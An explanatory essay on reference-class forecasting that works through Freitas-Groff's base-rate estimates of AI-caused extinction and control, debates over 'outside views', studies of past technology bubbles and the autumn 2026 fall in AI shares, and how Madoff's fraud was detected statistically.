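Freitas-Groff's estimate depended heavily on how he averaged his figures. About 50 percent of all megafauna (large animal) species died out soon after humans reached them. But humans are only one of eight living great ape species, and as far as he knows the other seven have not wiped out any species. The average per great ape species is therefore 50/8, or 6.25 percent. Across all of the roughly 450 primate species, the average is 50/450, or about 0.11 percent.

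The arithmetic mean of the three figures is (50 + 6.25 + 0.11) / 3, or about 19 percent. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff turned each probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 1, 1/15 and 1/899. Their product is 1/13,485, and the cube root of that is about 1/23.8, which is equivalent to a probability of 1 in 24.8, or about 4 percent.

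The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest figure, while the geometric mean is much more sensitive to the lowest. If the third figure were a hundred times smaller, the arithmetic mean would still be about 19 percent, but the geometric mean would fall below 1 percent. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff's classes contain several zeros, including the effect on island birds of introducing plant-eating mammals. He therefore replaced each zero with the next lowest value in its class, which statisticians call *winsorising*.

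For the chance of extinction within fifty years, Freitas-Groff gives an arithmetic mean of 3.75 percent across all the classes and a geometric mean of 0.03 percent, a difference of more than a hundredfold. Allowing for other ways of interpreting and combining the classes, he puts the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

Which mean is right depends on what the figures represent. If exactly one of the three descriptions of humans is right, and each is equally likely, the overall chance of extinction is the arithmetic mean. If all three figures are rough measurements of the same quantity, and each could be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more, the geometric mean is more sensible. One of Muehlhauser's readers noted that a standard statistical method for combining computer models assumes that only one is correct. In tests, which could settle the question because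 the right answers were known, that method did worse than a version that allowed for mixtures.

The three megafauna figures are also less independent than they look, because they all come from dividing one observation, what humans did to large animals, by different numbers. A critic could say that dividing by 450 primate species counts hundreds of species that are irrelevant to superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans may be a special case, but also that they are probably the most intelligent species, which would make the undivided figure the relevant one.

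### Why the figures for control are higher

Freitas-Groff was surprised by how much higher the estimates for control were. Averaged over the classes, AI would control 16 or 26 percent of the resources now available to humans, depending on which mean is used, with a range from 5 to 60 percent. No invention has caused human extinction, but several have transformed the world. Humans also use about half of all land, and governments and companies hold a large share of the world's assets.

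These figures are rough even by the study's own standards. They combine fixed shares, such as the share of land that humans use, with the probability that an invention transforms the world. The 30.5 percent for AI's share of the economy also looks wrong, because the seven estimates listed for that class range from 52 to 69 percent. Governments and companies consist of people, who often hand over their resources willingly.

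In replies to readers on the EA Forum, Freitas-Groff explained that the range of 5 to 60 percent describes how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do. Control in this sense need not be a disaster, because people could still be deciding what the systems do. He guessed loosely that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 percent of the future.

One reader suggested that the arrival of AI may be more like *Homo sapiens* meeting other human species, which competed with it for the same food and territory, than like humans meeting mammoths. Freitas-Groff had left out this reference class, but he had looked into it and found about 18 such species, of which perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*. That is about 6 percent, close to his estimate for species in general. He thought the evidence too unclear to include as a separate class, but he gave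 the species class more weight because of it.

Another reader worried that the study would give people a false sense of security, because its list of differences between AI and past cases mattered more than its numbers. If AI differs from every class in the same dangerous way, all the estimates are too low, and averaging them can't correct the error. The adjustment at the end is meant to account for such differences, and Freitas-Groff's own final probabilities were higher than the study's. But the adjustment is an inside view, and two people who accept the same average can still disagree about how far to move from it.

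### How far the evidence for outside views extends

Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term "outside view" is partly a warning about this kind of exercise. Besides reference class forecasting, he had heard people use the term for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, distrusting ideas that sound weird, and averaging the results of several methods with intuitive weights. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

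Kokotajlo had no objection to most of these methods, but he objected to people trusting them on the strength of experiments that had tested something else. A person who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset, or may only find the idea strange. He particularly disliked seeing people take some outside views, add an inside view if they felt like experts, and weight everything by intuition. He did not think that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on forecasting tournaments, advised this, or that the tournament results supported it.

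One reader replied that most of the methods on the list do belong together, because they are forms of statistical reasoning that need no model of the causes. Deferring to experts, for example, assumes that experts are usually right about their subject. Even distrust of weird ideas can work this way. Someone who gets a flyer in the street about a secret cancer treatment that uses entangled particles can dismiss it without knowing any physics, because nearly all such flyers are wrong. The reader also thought the tournaments gave some support to the whole group of methods, since they showed how badly people forecast complicated events when they ignore statistics.

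The reader recalled, for example, an argument that AI had reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched the power of an insect's brain, and so would reach human intelligence when computers matched a human brain. People had compared AI systems to insects before. One writer thought in 1990 that AI had recently reached that level, and another wrote in 1998 that it had done so in the 1970s. The reader took these cases as a sign that people form this impression easily and that it is unreliable. Someone else answered that at least one of the old comparisons was probably a quip, and that newer researchers were comparing the behaviour of AI systems with that of insects. The reader accepted that careful comparisons belong in a different reference class. Even a vague class was useful, because it prompted people to ask what the comparison was based on.

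The reader made an exception for averaging several methods, which did not seem to be the same kind of statistical reasoning. The experiments give averaging some support, since it was part of the training that improved forecasts in Chang and colleagues' tournaments, but the researchers did not separate its effect from that of the rest of the training.

### Reference class tennis with many classes

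Combining classes is also supposed to end reference class tennis. Yudkowsky complained that everyone who takes an outside view seems to use a different class and get a different answer. If each side has to include its preferred class in the same average, neither can win just by refusing to consider the other's.

Freitas-Groff admits that history is consistent with a wide range of probabilities, but he thinks the range is informative. Some classes are more plausible than others, and laying them out shows which ones a forecaster has to rely on to get a very high or very low number. By his account, only the class in which humans wiped out large animals gives a chance of extinction well into double digits. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not should therefore be able to explain why AI is closer to that case than to all the others, or offer a causal argument that doesn't depend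 on past cases. Someone who puts the chance below one in a million has to explain why that class deserves almost no weight.

This improves on an argument in which each side names one class, because the two sides can then debate the weights and calculate how much they matter. With only the two classes that Freitas-Groff trusts most, equal weights give a 3.3 percent chance of extinction. Giving the species class nine times the weight of the other threats raises it to 6.0 percent, and the reverse lowers it to 0.7 percent. Two people who disagree this much about the weights are still within a factor of ten of each other, much closer than the means of the two classes.

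The range is only as informative as the list of classes behind it. Someone who wanted a low number could add volcanoes, solar storms and a dozen other threats that rarely kill anyone, and count each as a separate class. Freitas-Groff guards against this by giving less weight to classes that repeat each other, but he has to judge which ones do. One of Muehlhauser's readers proposed choosing the classes before looking at the question, which is close to Lovallo's advice. Freitas-Groff chose the classes, saw the results and set the weights himself, but he published the spreadsheet and invited readers to change the weights.

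Kokotajlo's critic pointed out that forecasters in the tournaments were also free to choose their reference classes. A question about a coup, for example, belongs to many classes, and forecasters had to pick by intuition, yet many did well. This suggests that the freedom to choose doesn't always make reference classes useless. But the forecasters could learn from their scores which kinds of class to trust.

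Computer scientists have a stricter way to use many classes at once, which Roth and Tolbert call *multicalibration*. They adjust a model until its predictions match the observed outcomes within every class on a chosen list, rather than averaging the rates of different classes. A hospital could require its readmission predictions to be right on average for smokers, for people over seventy, and for patients with diabetes. It then doesn't have to choose among the three classes, because one model fits them all. The method needs outcomes for many patients in each class, so it can't replace judgment for a technology with no outcomes yet.

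### Lists of past scares

A class can also be one-sided because of how people collected it. Critics of worries about AI often list earlier technologies that frightened people and turned out to be fine. *The representation of adolescent social media use* (2025) mentions fears of "reading addiction" in the eighteenth century and "radio addiction" in the 1940s, and later fears about television and games. *Social media and moral panics* adds cheap crime stories known as penny dreadfuls, pinball machines, comic books and violent videos. Socrates thought that writing would make young people forgetful.

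Such lists do show that people are quick to fear what is new. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* found that people with personal experience of a technology were less likely to believe it corrupts the young. They may have learned that it is harmless or stopped noticing its effects. Either way, strong fears among people who have never used a technology are weak evidence that it is dangerous.

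Lists of past fears that now seem silly don't show that most fears are false, because the people who made the lists were looking for silly ones. In 2024 a blogger responded to a Twitter thread that compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. The blogger called this argument the "coffeepocalypse" and could not see how it was supposed to work. Everyone already knew that people had at least once worried about something harmless, so one more example should hardly change anyone's mind. A case drawn at random from all past worries would be a little more informative, but nobody had chosen coffee at random. The fears about coffee were not entirely false either, since kings had feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and coffeehouses did play a part in the French Revolution.

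The blogger's own side had used the same kind of argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell liked to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. This shows that an expert can be wrong to call something impossible, but not how often experts make that mistake. People were right, for example, to call perpetual motion machines impossible.

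A fair list would have to include the warnings that came true and the dangers people took too lightly. The blogger's examples are tobacco, lead in petrol, global warming and the painkiller OxyContin. The European Environment Agency has published two reports on similar cases, in which nobody acted on early warnings. But those reports are biased in the opposite direction, towards warnings that proved right. The second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that the first left out false alarms.

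For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts on regulation and precaution. They found 88 cases in which governments had supposedly acted against a risk that was tiny or didn't exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner concluded that only four were genuine false alarms, including the American swine flu campaign of 1976. In most of the others, the risk was real or still in dispute, or the government had never regulated it.

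The figure of four out of 88 is a good reason to check a list of false alarms before using it, but it doesn't measure how often warnings turn out to be false. Someone had already called all 88 cases false alarms, and they covered only health and environmental regulation. Measuring how often warnings are false would require collecting them as people made them and following each one to its outcome.

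Suppose a historian checked 200 past warnings about new technologies and found that 50 came true. One author could write a convincing book about the 150 false alarms and another about the 50 disasters, but the base rate is 25 percent. Now suppose 120 of the warnings were about the corruption of youth, and only five of those came true. Of the other 80, which were about physical harm, 45 came true, or 56 percent. Warnings about comic books and pinball would lower the overall rate but provide little evidence about the danger of a new chemical, or of an AI system that might kill people.

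The historian's list would still leave out harms that nobody warned about, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. These harms affect how reassured people should be when nobody has given a warning, though not how often warnings come true.

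## What past technology bubbles predict

Researchers have tried to follow investment booms to their outcomes, though nobody has collected warnings about new technologies as people made them and tracked those in the same way. Good records of share prices exist and booms are common enough to count, so anyone who compares AI to the railway mania can check the comparison against many other cases.

Recent commentary often relies on a few famous booms. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that AI spending resembles the booms in canals, railways and the internet, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). Liaquat Ahamed, a historian of finance writing in Fortune (2026), put planned AI spending at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2 to 3 percent of GDP, and compared it with the American railway boom that ended in the crash of 1873. These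 booms are famous partly because they ended badly, so they can't show how often booms end that way.

### Four counts of booms and busts

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland examined 58 technologies for their book *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). Some, such as aeroplanes, transistors and broadcast radio, attracted bubbles, while others, including lasers, FM radio and the refrigerant Freon, became large businesses without one. They explain the difference with four factors. A bubble is more likely when nobody knows how a technology will make money, when investors can buy *pure plays* (companies that depend almost entirely on it), when inexperienced investors can join in, and when a persuasive story about the future gives everyone the same expectations. They combine the factors into a score from 0 to 8, and in 2025 Goldfarb gave AI an 8.

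In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), the financial economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You looked for US industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such rises since the 1920s. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by at least 40 percent within two years, which they counted as a crash. Steeper rises ended in crashes more often, with a crash rate of about 20 percent after a rise of 50 percent and about 80 percent after a rise of 150 percent.

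*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarises William Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea found about 200 booms that required a physical buildout, such as British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four of these ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak.

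Deutsche Bank's analysts studied 19 *general-purpose technologies*, which many industries use, such as railways, electricity and semiconductors. They checked AI against five market signals and found that it had triggered three. 中财网's *德银警示：AI股票三大信号已亮红灯 回调风险逼近* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, says that leading AI shares had doubled in two years, that they were expensive, and that AI companies made up about 30 percent of the value of the hundred largest US companies, a concentration that only railways had exceeded. The analysts saw no recession, funding squeeze or wave of bankruptcies. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, quotes them as writing that a sharp fall becomes more likely as more signals appear, but that history does not necessarily point to an imminent one.

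| Study | Cases | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb and Kirsch | 58 technologies | Whether a bubble formed | AI scores 8 out of 8 |
| Greenwood and colleagues | 40 steep rises in industry share prices | Fall of at least 40% within two years | 21 of 40 crashed |
| Warren and Gildea | About 200 buildout booms | Bust | About 3 in 4 went bust |
| Deutsche Bank | 19 general-purpose technologies | Sharp fall in share prices | AI sets off 3 of 5 signals |

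### How far to trust the counts

Greenwood and colleagues selected industries by how much prices rose, regardless of what happened next, so their count includes 19 booms that did not crash. An investor could have applied the same rule at the time. Goldfarb and Kirsch also include uneventful cases, such as the laser.

Deutsche Bank's list has the opposite gap. It leaves out technologies that attracted a boom and then failed, because a technology becomes known as general-purpose only after many industries have adopted it. The list can show how shares behaved when a technology succeeded, but not how likely AI is to succeed.

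Warren and Gildea do not define a boom in their summary, and their rate depends on the definition. If 150 of the 200 buildouts ended in a bust, the rate would be 75 percent. Adding another 100 that grew so steadily that nobody thought of them as booms would lower it to 50 percent.

Their figure is higher than the 53 percent that Greenwood and colleagues found, but the two may not conflict, because Greenwood and colleagues counted only crashes within two years. If a boom has a 15 percent chance of ending each year, 28 percent of booms will end within two years and 73 percent within eight. A figure such as "three in four" is therefore little help in predicting next year unless it comes with a time period.

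It is also unclear whether AI belongs in Greenwood and colleagues' class of price rises, which must beat the market by 100 percentage points. If AI shares only just doubled in two years while the market also rose, they fell short of that threshold, and the crash rate for smaller rises would be a better guide.

Another weakness is how the researchers chose their criteria. In *The 4 Things You Need for a Tech Bubble*, the journalist Brian Merchant explains that Goldfarb and Kirsch first gathered as many technology bubbles as they could and then worked out what the bubbles had in common. Factors chosen this way will fit the cases they came from, so a proper test would score technologies outside the original 58 before anyone knows how they turned out. AI is such a case, but Goldfarb scored it when much of Wall Street was already talking about a bubble, and he had to judge for himself how much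 uncertainty or how good a story deserved the top score. One critic thought that far fewer novices were buying shares in 2025 than at the peak in 2000, and that 1998 was a better comparison.

Deutsche Bank's analysts have five signals and only 19 technologies. Five signals that can each be on or off have 32 possible combinations, so at least 13 combinations don't appear among the technologies. Even if the analysts only count how many signals are on, they have six groups with an average of about three technologies in each.

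The three signals that AI set off are also weaker evidence than three separate warnings would be, because one rise in price could set off all of them. Suppose AI companies make up 18 percent of the market and their shares double while all others stay flat. AI companies then make up 36/118 of the market, or about 31 percent. If profits have not changed, their shares are also twice as expensive relative to profits.

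The analysts also found that shares in information technologies usually peaked relative to the market about 5.4 years after the technology's launch. Any forecast for AI based on this average depends on which product counts as the launch. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would put the peak in the spring of 2028, while counting from GPT-3, the earlier language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, would put it in late 2025.

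There are fewer independent cases than technologies. Merchant names aviation and broadcast radio as two of the closest matches to AI, but both had share bubbles that burst in the 1929 crash, so whatever else caused that crash affected both. Many of Gildea's 200 booms probably shared crashes too. A bust rate of 75 percent would have a margin of error of about six percentage points if all 200 were independent, but about 15 points if they belonged to 30 separate episodes.

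The warnings still have some value. Although the studies use different rules, they all suggest that a large fall is common after a boom like this one. The chance of a bust in AI shares was clearly higher than for an ordinary industry, and any estimate from a third to four fifths would have been defensible.

### The case against calling AI a bubble

A forecaster who starts from these rates should still adjust them for the details of AI. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, tried to do so in May 2026. They begin with a definition. The price of an asset, P, is the sum of its fundamental value, F, and a bubble component, B:

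P = F + B.

An asset's fundamental value is what its future profits are worth today, allowing for delay and risk. The bubble component is the rest of the price, which people pay only because they expect to resell the asset for more.

Investors can do this knowingly. Suppose they want an average return of r a year, do not mind risk, and believe that the bubble has a chance q of bursting each year. In every year that it survives, the bubble component has to grow by a factor of

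(1 + r) / (1 − q).

Suppose an asset has a 20 percent chance each year of crashing and becoming worthless. For investors to earn 5 percent a year on average, its price has to rise by about 31 percent in each year without a crash. This may help explain a puzzling result in Greenwood and colleagues' study. Steep price rises made a crash more likely, but average returns afterwards were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. A high chance of a crash is therefore not enough to show that investors are making a mistake.

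Nobody can observe a share's fundamental value, F. Suppose a share costs $100, the company will make $5 of profit per share next year, and investors want a return of 10 percent. If profits grow by 4 percent a year forever, the share is worth 5/(0.10 − 0.04), or about $83, and the price is too high. If they grow by 6 percent, it is worth $125 and the price is too low. For AI, people disagree about growth by much more than two percentage points.

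Wang and Chen divide the AI industry into layers, from chips and data centres to AI models and the applications that use them. They think prices are most likely to no longer reflect profits at private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They consider the prices of the largest infrastructure suppliers much better supported. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, took in $81.6 billion in one quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with localised bubbles.

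That conclusion is plausible but hard to refute, because someone who holds it can say the bubble was in application companies if they collapse and somewhere else if they don't. Nvidia's revenue also depends on the boom more than it appears to, because it comes largely from other companies' spending on data centres. It would shrink quickly if those companies decided they had built too much.

Better evidence would be that customers pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres. Warren and Gildea think they do. In past busts, companies had built ahead of paying customers, but revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. The companies have committed to many more, and Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow 64 percent a year for two years to cover those. That would bring revenue to about 2.7 times today's level. If that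 only just covers the costs, growth of 30 percent a year would leave revenue at about 63 percent of what is needed.

Some of the revenue may also come from the AI industry itself. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything. The International Monetary Fund counted 14 such circular deals in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Companies had put up nearly $1 trillion in shares and debt in return for promises of about $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If 30% of the revenue in Warren and Gildea's estimate came from AI companies spending their investors' money, the rest would only just cover the cost of the data centres.

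The Chinese commentary also points out that many internet companies of the 1990s had no profits and depended on selling new shares, so a fall in share prices could ruin them. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can pay for much of their AI spending from other businesses. This is the kind of causal difference Yudkowsky asks for, and it is a good reason to expect the largest companies to survive a crash, but a weaker reason to expect no crash. The investor Ruchir Sharma argued in *Foreign Affairs* that these companies are borrowing more, and that leases and other off-balance-sheet obligations will add about $3 trillion over ten years. 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, lists his four signs of a bubble: investors have paid too much, own too much, built too much and borrowed too much. Sharma expected rising interest rates to end the boom.

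The most ambitious argument that AI is not a bubble is that it may soon do most people's jobs. If so, even $1 trillion a year could be a sensible investment, and none of the 58 technologies in Goldfarb and Kirsch's book would be a good precedent. But their method gives points for a persuasive story whether or not it is true, and a promise to transform the whole economy is the kind of story that leads to a high bubble score. Someone who believes the story because of the evidence has a reason to set the score aside. Someone who is unsure has to investigate what AI systems can do, because a history of share prices can't show that.

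### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite both reached records on 6 October 2026. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, a Wall Street Journal article by Lang and Uberti (2026), describes a 13 percent fall in the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on 29 October and a 29 percent fall in Intel's the next day. Each fall was the company's worst on record.

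On 5 November, after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, Nasdaq 100 companies were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value in one day. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the selling to fears that the new Congress would slow the construction of data centres, and to higher interest rates, which had made it harder for smaller companies to raise money. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, had lost at least half their value in a month.

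Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, in the largest such sale ever. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, reported that the price rose from $83 to a peak of $115.10 and closed the next day at $88.30. On that second day the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent, which left it more than 10 percent below its record, and the Nasdaq lost its gains for the year. The companies in the Nasdaq had lost more than $4 trillion in a week, as Lang and Goldfarb (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Bust Deepens $4 Trillion AI Wipeout on Wall Street*, reported. (This Goldfarb is a journalist at the Wall Street Journal, not the economist.)

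Two days later their colleague Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compared the falls with those of 2000. He measured how far seven technology companies listed in both years had dropped from their highs. Intel had lost 60 percent by the end of 2000 and 64 percent by November 2026, while Nvidia had lost 62 percent and 48 percent. The seven falls average 52 percent in 2000 and 51 percent in 2026.

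The match is striking but partly a product of how Mackintosh chose the companies. All seven survived the dot-com crash, and including companies that went bankrupt would make 2000 look much worse. Some of the falls in 2026 also had causes specific to the company. Nvidia's shares dropped more than 25 percent after a scandal in which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job. Mackintosh points to a larger difference: a recession followed the dot-com crash and led to another deep fall in 2001. In November 2026 nobody knew whether either would happen again.

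Within a week, Deutsche Bank gave two different impressions of what history predicts, depending on the past cases it used. On 26 November, *Tech-Aktien im Fokus* (2026) reported that the bank expected the selling to end soon and the S&P 500 to reach 9,000, about 30 percent above its level on 20 November. Earlier shocks to technology shares had taken six to eight weeks to reach the bottom, and this one had begun in mid-October. The bank's study of 19 technologies, with its three warning signals, appeared in the press on 1 December. Both forecasts can be right, because the first covers weeks and the second covers years.

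The fall does not yet prove that AI was a bubble, because that depends on later returns, most of which are still to come. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value after the dot-com boom, yet someone who bought at the peak and held for twenty years made a large profit. The fall does count against Wang and Chen's view of which layers were safest, since chip makers were among the companies that lost the most.

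### Share prices and what a technology can do

All four studies measure what happened to investors. That is the right outcome to look at when deciding whether to buy shares in AI companies, but not when judging whether AI will work, spread or do harm.

Railways and the internet both spread after their crashes. British railway shares peaked in 1845, and the network more than doubled in length over the next five years as companies finished lines they had already begun. About 400 million people used the internet in 2000, when internet shares collapsed, and about a billion did in 2005. FA Magazine (2025) observes that the companies that built railways, electricity grids and fibre-optic networks went bust, but nobody tore up the tracks or dug up the cables. New owners used them, often after a painful delay. (Tooze would call this another precedent with a comforting end, though it is comforting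 only to people who wanted the technology to spread.)

The falls in share prices in autumn 2026 also had little to do with AI systems being weaker than people thought. Alphabet's shares fell partly because its search advertising was growing more slowly, and one cause was that people were using Google's own "AI mode" instead of ordinary search. Intel expected to sell fewer chips for personal computers because the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive. In both cases, heavy use of AI helped to push down a technology company's share price. AI companies kept releasing more capable models during the same weeks.

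One has to know why share prices fell before drawing any conclusion about the technology. A fall would be evidence about capabilities if it happened because customers had tried AI systems and found them useless. Some investors did doubt that the spending would pay off, but a company can fail to profit from a powerful system, for instance because competitors offer similar ones and force it to charge less.

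A fall can also affect what companies build later. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 percent of the data-centre capacity that the United States was due to add in 2028. If that happened, developers would have less computing power to train and run new systems, and progress might slow.

Whether a technology had a bubble is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Freon was among the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, though it never had a bubble. The British bicycle boom ended in a bust, but that did not mean bicycles were useless or especially dangerous.

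A fair test of whether bubbles predict harm would record both the harm each technology did and its share price, but none of the four studies did this. If harmful and harmless technologies have had busts equally often, a crash in AI shares should not change people's estimate of the danger. Nobody has shown that dangerous technologies have busts less often, as they would need to do before treating a crash as proof that the warnings were hype.

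### How a bubble could still lead to harm

A bubble can still affect how much harm a technology does by changing how companies and governments behave. The four studies contain no figures on accidents or safety spending, so the arguments for this rest on people's incentives during and after a boom.

During a boom, companies may release systems too early. Suppose a developer needs three more months to test a model, and a competitor is ready to launch. If investors are about to choose which of the two to fund, the delay could cost the developer billions, while other people might bear most of the harm from an accident. Steamboat companies once neglected safety for similar reasons. But a boom also makes it easier to be careful, because a developer with plenty of money can afford more testers and does not need next month's sales to survive. Which effect is larger depends on whether investors reward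 careful companies or only fast ones.

A boom also rewards exaggeration. Deliberately lying to investors is fraud, but sincere overconfidence can also do damage. A hospital that believes a salesman's account of a diagnostic system may stop having doctors check its results. The harm then comes from the system being less capable than people think, so if AI is overhyped, that is a reason to worry about this kind of accident. People who have heard that every new product will change the world may also dismiss a real warning about a dangerous one as more advertising.

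Governments have reasons to be lenient while a boom lasts. The Bank for International Settlements worries that the world economy is unusually dependent on this one. A minister who thinks a strict safety rule would set off a crash has a motive to delay it, even if it is a good rule. But the midterm elections suggest that a boom can also provoke opposition. Candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction won partly because voters objected to the construction itself.

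People would lose jobs and savings in an AI bust even if AI itself never hurt anyone. The economist Servaas Storm argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* that the end of the data-centre boom will be expensive for society as well as for investors. Sharma expects the damage to spread from the United States to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies supply the industry.

The effect of a bust on the danger from AI is harder to predict. The Chinese commentary that compares AI with the dot-com boom counts large companies' ability to postpone projects and shrink non-core activities in a downturn as a strength. Safety research could easily be one of those activities, because it brings in little revenue and its benefits are hard to measure. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on making its models more capable and $500 million on making them safe. If it cuts the first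 budget by a fifth and the second by half, progress slows a little, but safety spending falls from 5 percent of capabilities spending to about 3 percent.

A bust would also change who develops AI. Sharma expects most of the about 70,000 AI start-ups to disappear and the few survivors to keep developing the technology. With fewer competitors, the survivors might feel less pressure to rush, and regulators would have fewer companies to inspect. But bankrupt companies would sell their data centres cheaply, as telecommunications companies did with their fibre-optic cables after 2000. Cheap computing power would help universities and hospitals, but also people who want to use AI for crime and could not afford it during the boom.

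These effects oppose each other, and share prices do not show which is stronger. More useful evidence would be how long developers test their systems before release, how many safety researchers they keep when they cut staff, and who buys the data centres.

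## What known fraud patterns predict

Past cases are a better guide to fraud than to booms, because investigators know how the common frauds work, while economists can count how often booms end in a bust without knowing what ends them. A company that invents sales can't collect cash from customers who don't exist, so unpaid bills pile up in its accounts. A Ponzi scheme earns no investment profits, so its manager always needs new investors and can't let anyone count the assets. Courts and regulators have documented many such cases, and someone who suspects a new one can often confirm it or rule it out with the right records.

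### Madoff's smooth returns

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme from at least the early 1990s until he confessed in December 2008. Much of the money reached him through *feeder funds*, which collected it from investors and passed it on. He said he earned investors' returns with a split-strike conversion, a strategy in which the manager buys shares that follow a stock index, buys options that limit the loss if the index falls, and pays for those options by selling others that give up part of the gain if it rises. If the index stands at 100 and the options take effect at 95 and 105, the investment can gain or lose at most about 5 percent in a month. Between those limits it moves with the index, so if the index falls by 3 percent, the investment falls by roughly 3 percent.

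A fund that used this strategy should have lost money in many of the months when the market fell. Harry Markopolos, a money manager in Boston, noticed that Madoff's funds rarely did. His employer had asked him to copy the strategy to compete for Madoff's clients. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009), written for a House of Representatives committee, Markopolos recalls that Madoff reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 fell in 28. If an honest manager using the strategy had a one-in-five chance of losing money each month, independent of the other months, the chance of three or fewer losses in 87 months would be about 1 in 140,000.

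Markopolos also had a close precedent in a similar product his firm had run. It earned about two thirds of the market's return with a third of the risk, and it often lagged the market before catching up. He then checked whether anyone could carry out the strategy on Madoff's scale. Figures printed in the Wall Street Journal showed that too few of the necessary options existed. This check took less than half an hour and didn't require judging Madoff's character.

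After Madoff confessed, Bernard and Boyle simulated the strategy he claimed to use in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (2009), using market data from December 1990 to October 2008. They compared the results with those that Fairfield Sentry, one of his feeder funds, had reported. Volatility here is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how much they vary.

| | Average yearly return | Yearly volatility |
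|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| S&P 500 with dividends reinvested | 9.64% | 14.28% |
| Simulated split-strike strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% |

Madoff's reported return was believable, but the reported volatility was less than a quarter of what the strategy produced in simulation. With more realistic option prices, the simulated return was also about five points lower. Sherwood News counts gains in 198 of the fund's 215 months, with a worst month of −0.64 percent. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How*, a trade article, reported in 2001 that traders and other money managers were already questioning how steady the returns were, though not necessarily their size.

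Bernard and Boyle question whether unusual skill at picking shares could explain Madoff's returns. They cite a calculation that his picks would have needed to add 8.5 percent a year, and argue that someone that skilled would not have needed to buy so much protection against losses.

A fraudster has good reasons to invent a smooth record. Cautious investors like one, and a bad month might prompt withdrawals that a Ponzi scheme can't pay. An honest manager has to report whatever the fund earned. But a smooth record is suspicious only when it doesn't fit what the fund claims to do. A savings account, for example, legitimately never has a losing month.

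Markopolos reached the right conclusion, but some of his arguments were weaker. He thought the strategy would struggle to earn anything after fees, which is more pessimistic than the simulation. He also told Congress that Madoff's returns had a 6 percent correlation with the market, and that he wouldn't have questioned anything from 30 to 60 percent. According to Bernard and Boyle, his 2005 report gave a correlation of 0.3, and 0.06 was the beta, which measures how far a fund tends to move when the market moves by one percent. A correlation of 0.3 was acceptable by his own rule. Bernard and Boyle calculate that it should have been above 0.73 under their assumptions, so 0.3 was suspicious, but for a reason Markopolos had not given.

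### How much a suspicious record proves

A very smooth record is stronger evidence of fraud if few honest funds have one. As an invented example, suppose that 1 percent of funds are frauds, and that 50 percent of the frauds and 0.5 percent of the honest funds have very smooth records. Among 10,000 funds, 100 are frauds, and 50 of those have such a record. About 50 of the 9,900 honest funds have one too. A fund with a very smooth record is therefore about as likely to be a fraud as not.

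The 1 percent is the *prior*, the probability before taking the record into account, and the 50 percent is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the fund is a fraud than if it is honest, here 50/0.5, or 100. To get from prior to posterior, one multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

(1/99) × 100 = 100/99, or about 50 percent.

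If 5 percent of honest funds had equally smooth records, the likelihood ratio would be 10 and the posterior probability of fraud only about 9 percent. An investor who knows only that frauds tend to have smooth records can't tell these two situations apart, because they differ in how rare such records are among honest funds.

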